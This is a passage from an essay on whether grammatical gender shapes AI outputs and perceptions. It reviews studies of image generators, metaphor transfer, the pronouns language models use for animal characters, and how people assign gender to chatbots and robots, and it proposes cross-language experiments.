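Some of the study's prompts also happened to use a fixed-gender noun. To avoid job titles, they described "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", and the word for "person" is feminine in French (*personne*), German, Italian and Spanish. These prompts usually reduced the bias, but the pictures still showed more men than women for most occupations. Perhaps *personne* is so common in text about men that its gender has little effect on a generator, while a rarer word like *sentinelle* is more easily affected by the forms around it.

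### Separating the noun from its agreement

Plural nouns would better separate the effect of the noun from the effect of the gendered words around it. French *trois sentinelles au travail* ("three guards at work") contains no feminine article or participle, and German articles don't show gender in the plural either. If generators drew more women for the singular *une sentinelle engagée au travail* but not for the plural, the effect would come from the feminine article and participle. If they also drew more women for the plural, they must have learned to associate the noun itself with women.

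Researchers could also compare two French words for a person, the feminine *personne* and the masculine *individu*. They would have to subtract the difference between the English words "person" and "individual", which was 28 points for GPT Image 1.5 even though neither word has a grammatical gender.

We can learn little from these tests about nouns for objects, such as "bridge" or "spoon", because most GRAMVIS nouns name people, roles or human traits, and every prompt was for a picture of a person. A generator asked for a bridge will normally draw one, so the noun's gender could affect only subtler features, such as whether the bridge looks massive or slender.

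A few words on the list do name things, including Spanish *el perfume* and Italian *il ricamo* ("embroidery"). A prompt for a perfume "represented by a human" calls for a personification, like a painting of Death or Justice. Saeed and colleagues didn't report these words separately, but they have published their data set, so other researchers could check whether the pictures for these words show a man when the noun is masculine.

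## Metaphor and personification: people compared with objects, animals and machines

An image generator prompted for a perfume "represented by a human" has to draw somebody, but a reader can understand a metaphor without forming a full picture. For example, saying that a woman is a bridge between two families means that she connects people who would otherwise have little contact, and nobody has to picture her as made of stone or standing over a river.

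### How a metaphor transfers traits

Black (1977), in *More about metaphor*, gave one of the standard accounts of how metaphors work. A word like "bridge" carries implications, which are the things speakers commonly believe about bridges. Someone who hears a woman called a bridge applies the implications that can be made to fit her and ignores the rest. Black's example was "Marriage is a zero-sum game." In a zero-sum game, one player wins only what the other loses, so the listener has to think of the spouses as opponents and find something in a marriage for them to win.

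According to Black, the beliefs behind a metaphor needn't be true, as long as speakers of the language share them. Grammatical gender could therefore affect metaphors if it gives German and Spanish speakers different beliefs about bridges.

Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued in *Metaphors we live by* that metaphors organise much of everyday thought, and that each one highlights some aspects of a thing and hides others. People who talk about attacking and defending a position in an argument may overlook how much the two sides cooperate. Lakoff and Johnson also treat personification as a metaphor, which applies human traits to something nonhuman. Someone who says that inflation "robs" them of their savings is thinking of it as a thief.

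The traits a listener picks out also depend on the person described. Researchers in Italy gave 164 students sentences such as "This flute player is a butterfly" and asked for up to three adjectives that expressed the meaning. When the sentence compared someone to a nightmare (*incubo*), the most frequent adjective was "harsh" for a judge or a manager and "unskilled" for a window dresser or a hygienist. *Incubo* is masculine in all these sentences, so the difference can't come from its gender.

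The researchers also concluded that metaphors about men were easier to interpret. For jobs associated with men, 91 percent of the responses were grammatically correct adjectives if the sentence was about a man, and 75 percent if it was about a woman. But adjectives in the correct or the wrong gender together make up 93 to 94 percent of responses in every condition. The students seem to have thought of just as many adjectives for women, but written more of them in the masculine.

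### What a gender effect would require

Mihaylov and Shtedritski suggested that a model could pass on an object's gendered traits to a person through metaphor. For a comparison with a bridge to do this, the traits that the model associates with bridges must depend on the noun's grammatical gender, not only on what bridges are like. The metaphor must also transfer those traits to the person, and readers must perceive them as masculine or feminine.

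Most experiments on ordinary objects found little or no effect of noun gender on how people describe them, and nobody has separated gender from meaning in the descriptions that models write. A possible exception comes from the pandemic. In French and Spanish, the name of the disease, *COVID-19*, is feminine, while *coronavirus* is masculine. Shrum and Lowrey (2022), in *COVID-19 is feminine*, report that grammatical gender affected how dangerous French and Spanish speakers considered the threat and what precautions they intended to take, and attribute this to gender stereotypes. A metaphor could easily transfer a trait like danger to a person. However, a disease isn't the same thing as the virus that causes it, and people may judge the two differently for other reasons. French offers a better comparison, because people say both *la Covid* and *le Covid* for the same disease.

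Effects of grammatical gender may be easier to find for animals than for objects such as bridges. In *Grammatical Gender Effects on Cognition*, Vigliocco, Vinson and colleagues found that noun gender affected how similar Italian speakers judged animals to be and which words they said by mistake in place of others. They found no such effects for artefacts, and no comparable effects in German. They suggest that speakers learn the link between gender and sex from nouns for people, then extend it to other things that have a sex.

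Animal metaphors add a complication because the noun often changes with the person's gender. In Spanish, calling a man *un zorro* ("a fox") means he is cunning, but calling a woman *una zorra* is a sexual insult. Speakers have to learn each of these meanings separately, so the contrast is weak evidence of what grammar does by itself.

There is better evidence that readers perceive the words used in metaphors as gendered. In *Metaphor and gender*, Ahrens, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,060 Americans for 50 words from five common sources of metaphor: war, competition, buildings, journeys and plants. Some participants rated how masculine each word was, others how feminine, and a third group placed it on a single scale from masculine to feminine. Participants rated war words as the most masculine and plant words as the most feminine, and words for competition and buildings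 leaned masculine.

Ahrens and colleagues also describe journey words as more feminine, but this depends on the rating scale. The words leaned feminine only when participants placed them on a scale between masculine and feminine. Participants who rated only femininity put them below the midpoint. The list included "road", "support" and "foundation", but not "bridge". Participants saw the words alone, not in metaphors about people.

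Repeating the study in Spanish and German could show whether grammatical gender has an effect beyond the words' meanings. "War" is feminine in Spanish (*la guerra*) and masculine in German (*der Krieg*), while "journey" is masculine in Spanish (*el viaje*) and feminine in German (*die Reise*). If Spanish speakers still rated war much more masculine than a journey, meaning would clearly outweigh grammar.

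A gendered metaphor can affect how people judge someone's work. Ahrens and colleagues describe experiments by Elmore and Luna-Lucero in which people considered a man's discovery more important if it was described as a light bulb switching on, but not if it was described as a growing seedling. The opposite was true for a woman's discovery. German would again be a useful test, since its word for light bulb is feminine (*die Glühbirne*) and its word for seedling is masculine (*der Keimling*).

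What nobody has tested is whether metaphors transfer the traits that supposedly vary with gender.

### A thought experiment with the bridge

An experiment could ask a model to continue a description of a woman in German and in Spanish. The German version would begin *Sie ist eine Brücke zwischen den beiden Familien* and the Spanish one *Ella es un puente entre las dos familias*, which both mean "She is a bridge between the two families." Nobody has run this experiment, so what follows is a guess at what it would involve.

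If the conjecture is right, the woman compared to a bridge should come across as more graceful in German and tougher in Spanish. But the obvious way to continue is to describe her passing on news, inviting both sides to dinner and smoothing over quarrels, and none of this depends on whether bridges are elegant or sturdy.

Sturdiness could become relevant if the text went on to say how much strain she was under, since people know that bridges bear weight. The same is true in German, where a writer could call her *eine stabile Brücke* ("a stable bridge"). It's harder to think of a natural continuation in which a bridge's elegance would matter.

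Even if all the necessary effects exist, they have to be multiplied together. Let $d$ be how much the noun's gender raises the chance that a model treats elegance as typical of bridges, $s$ the share of bridge metaphors that transfer elegance to the person, and $r$ how much more feminine a person seems when that happens. The average effect on the person is then:

$$\text{shift}=d\times s\times r$$

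Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d$ is 10 percentage points, that one metaphor in 20 transfers elegance ($s=0.05$), and that an elegant person seems one point more feminine on a seven-point scale. The shift is then $0.1\times0.05\times1=0.005$ points, which no reader would notice. A text that dwelt on the bridge's beauty would have a much higher $s$, but $s$ is probably small in ordinary use. That would make the whole effect small even if gender considerably influenced descriptions of real bridges.

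The grammatical gender of a metaphor can also differ from the gender of the person it describes without seeming to bother anyone. A Spanish speaker can say of a man *es una máquina* ("he's a machine"), meaning that he's extremely good at something. *Máquina* is feminine, but people don't normally take the phrase as a remark about his masculinity.

The experiment would need a literal version of each sentence, such as "She keeps the two families in touch," because a model might write about such a woman differently in German and Spanish even without the bridge metaphor. Only a further difference with the metaphor would support the conjecture, and that difference should reverse for nouns whose genders in the two languages are the other way around, as in "She is the key to their reconciliation."

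### Animal characters in stories by language models

When a model writes about a talking animal, it may call the character "he", "she" or "it". *Neutrality Bites* gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, then arrives. The study used seven animals and four places, ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three levels of randomness, and sorted the resulting 23,800 stories by the pronouns used for the animal.

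The models avoided giving the animal a gender in 57 percent of the stories. They used a neutral pronoun, almost always "it", in 38 percent and just repeated the animal's name in 19 percent. When they gave the animal a gender, it was male 95 percent of the time (9,673 stories, compared with 513 for female animals). More than half of the female animals were cats, and only 8 of the 3,400 bears were female.

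The table gives the results in percent. The last column is calculated from the two before it. The human figures come from an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, in which 1,327 people continued nearly the same story.

| Author | No gender | Male | Female | Male, among animals with a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 99 |
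| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 97 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 75 |

People also preferred male animals, but less strongly than any of the models did. According to the paper, models were six times less likely than people to write about a female animal. That slightly overstates the gap, because people got only the version with a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 percent of the animals were female, so the ratio is closer to five.

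The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender as a precaution against bias, and argue that this hides female characters rather than making the stories fairer. Differences between models suggest that training matters, since GPT-5.1 wrote far more male animals than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. But ordinary English could explain much of the neutral wording. Both the models (96 percent) and people (64 percent) avoided gender most often for birds, probably because English speakers usually call a bird "it".

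This bias is a masculine default unrelated to grammatical gender, since the English nouns "bear" and "mouse" have none. The researchers say future work should look at languages like Spanish, but nobody seems to have repeated the test in such a language. The nearest comparison is Saeed and colleagues' work on image generators, which looked at pictures of people.

Translating the test directly into Spanish wouldn't work, because the usual Spanish words for all seven animals are masculine (*oso*, *pájaro*, *gato*, *perro*, *ratón*, *cerdo* and *conejo*). A count of pronouns and adjective endings would classify almost every animal as male, so it would measure grammatical agreement rather than the gender the model associates with the character.

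A better measure would be the name that a model gives the animal. The mouse is especially useful because the noun is masculine in Spanish (*el ratón*) but feminine in French (*la souris*) and German (*die Maus*). If a model gave the mouse a male name as often in French as in Spanish, the noun's gender would have made little difference. If it mostly chose female names in French, such as Sophie, the noun's gender would have outweighed a strong preference for male characters. Researchers would also have to check for famous mice, since a model may have learned the character's gender from a popular story.

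### The perceived gender of chatbots

People also personify the models. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults each hold five three-minute chats with a language model in October 2026. The participants knew they were talking to an AI system. Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine", and afterwards the participant rated it on the same scale, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine).

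Ratings followed the instructions, though they were less extreme. For the instruction to be "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. Fadaei and colleagues point out that this isn't how people would perceive a chatbot given no instruction about gender. They also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to perceive ChatGPT as male than as female, though this varied with the abilities and role it presented.

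Many participants said they based these judgments on style, treating emotional language as feminine and short, direct answers as masculine. Others went by the subject, including one who rated a chatbot meant to be very feminine as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Chatbots given the masculine instructions also seemed more masculine when talking about sports than about relationships.

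The experiment was in English, so noun gender played no part. Other features of a language can still give a chatbot a gender. Japanese has no grammatical gender, but it has several words for "I" that convey social gender, because people associate some with male speakers and others with female speakers. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that changing ChatGPT's word for "I" changed the gender that people perceived. Even *watashi* written in kanji seemed somewhat feminine, although the researchers had considered it hard to assign to a gender.

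### Words for robots and artificial intelligence

Only one experiment, a German one, seems to have tested noun gender directly on machines. *(Hu)man-Like Robots* (Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch, 2023) began by comparing 41 German speakers with 41 people who spoke only English. Each participant rated pictures of 15 robots on a scale from 0 (male) to 100 (female). The researchers called every robot a "robotic system", which is neuter in German.

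The more human a robot looked, the more male it seemed. The least humanlike robots had an average rating of 47.8 and the most humanlike 34.4, where lower ratings mean more male, even though the researchers had tried to avoid robots with obvious signs of gender. The German and English speakers' ratings didn't differ significantly.

*Roboter*, the German word for a robot, is masculine, and the neuter wording might have hidden the effect of its gender. In a second experiment, Roesler and colleagues therefore showed 111 Germans four robots that had looked neutral. One group read about a "machine" (feminine in German), another about an "automaton" (masculine) and the third about a "system" (neuter). The feminine noun didn't make the robots seem more female; the average ratings were 42.2 for "machine", 43.7 for "automaton" and 43.6 for "system".

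Participants also gave each robot a name. Judging from the published percentages, those who read the masculine noun chose 35 male names out of 148, compared with 24 for the feminine noun and 18 for the neuter one. Chance would produce differences this large about 5.5 percent of the time, just above the usual threshold for significance. Female names were rare for all three nouns, and the feminine noun had the fewest, with four.

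The abstract nevertheless says that masculine grammatical gender "tends to reinforce" the impression that a neutral robot is male, which is too strong. The test treated all the names as independent, but each participant named four robots, so one person who preferred male names could count four times. The three nouns also differ in meaning. "System" received the most functional names, such as "helper", perhaps because it sounds less like an individual than "automaton" does.

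A robot's appearance has clearer effects. Grassini and Guidi (2026) showed 329 people a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot, in some cases with a description of its personality. Participants considered the masculine robot more suitable for tasks like repairing a bike or guarding a home, but appearance made no difference for tasks like caring for a child. They also judged a robot to be more humanlike when a stereotypically masculine or feminine personality matched its looks. People therefore apply some of their ideas about men and women to a machine that looks like a man or a woman, but the German results suggest that the gender of a noun isn't enough to make them do this.

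There seem to be no such experiments on chatbots in German, French, Spanish or Russian. These languages would suit one well, because "artificial intelligence" is feminine in German (*künstliche Intelligenz*), French and Spanish but masculine in Russian (*iskusstvennyj intellekt*). In experiments on other abstract ideas, people imagined those with feminine nouns as female and gave them female voices. But that result may not apply to someone who is chatting with an AI system and has no voice to choose.

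"Assistant" is different because it's a noun for a person. A French company that calls its chatbot *votre assistante* has chosen the form for a woman, whereas *votre assistant* could refer to a man or be the generic masculine. Any effect of *assistante* could therefore come from its meaning rather than its grammatical gender alone.

In Russian, researchers could make a comparison within one language by introducing the same chatbot to some people as a *nejroset'* ("neural network"), which is feminine, and to others as a *čat-bot*, which is masculine. They would have to keep the chatbot from describing its own past actions, because Russian past-tense verbs in the first person show the speaker's gender. "I found it" is *ja našël* from a man and *ja našla* from a woman, and one such verb would probably influence people more than the noun.
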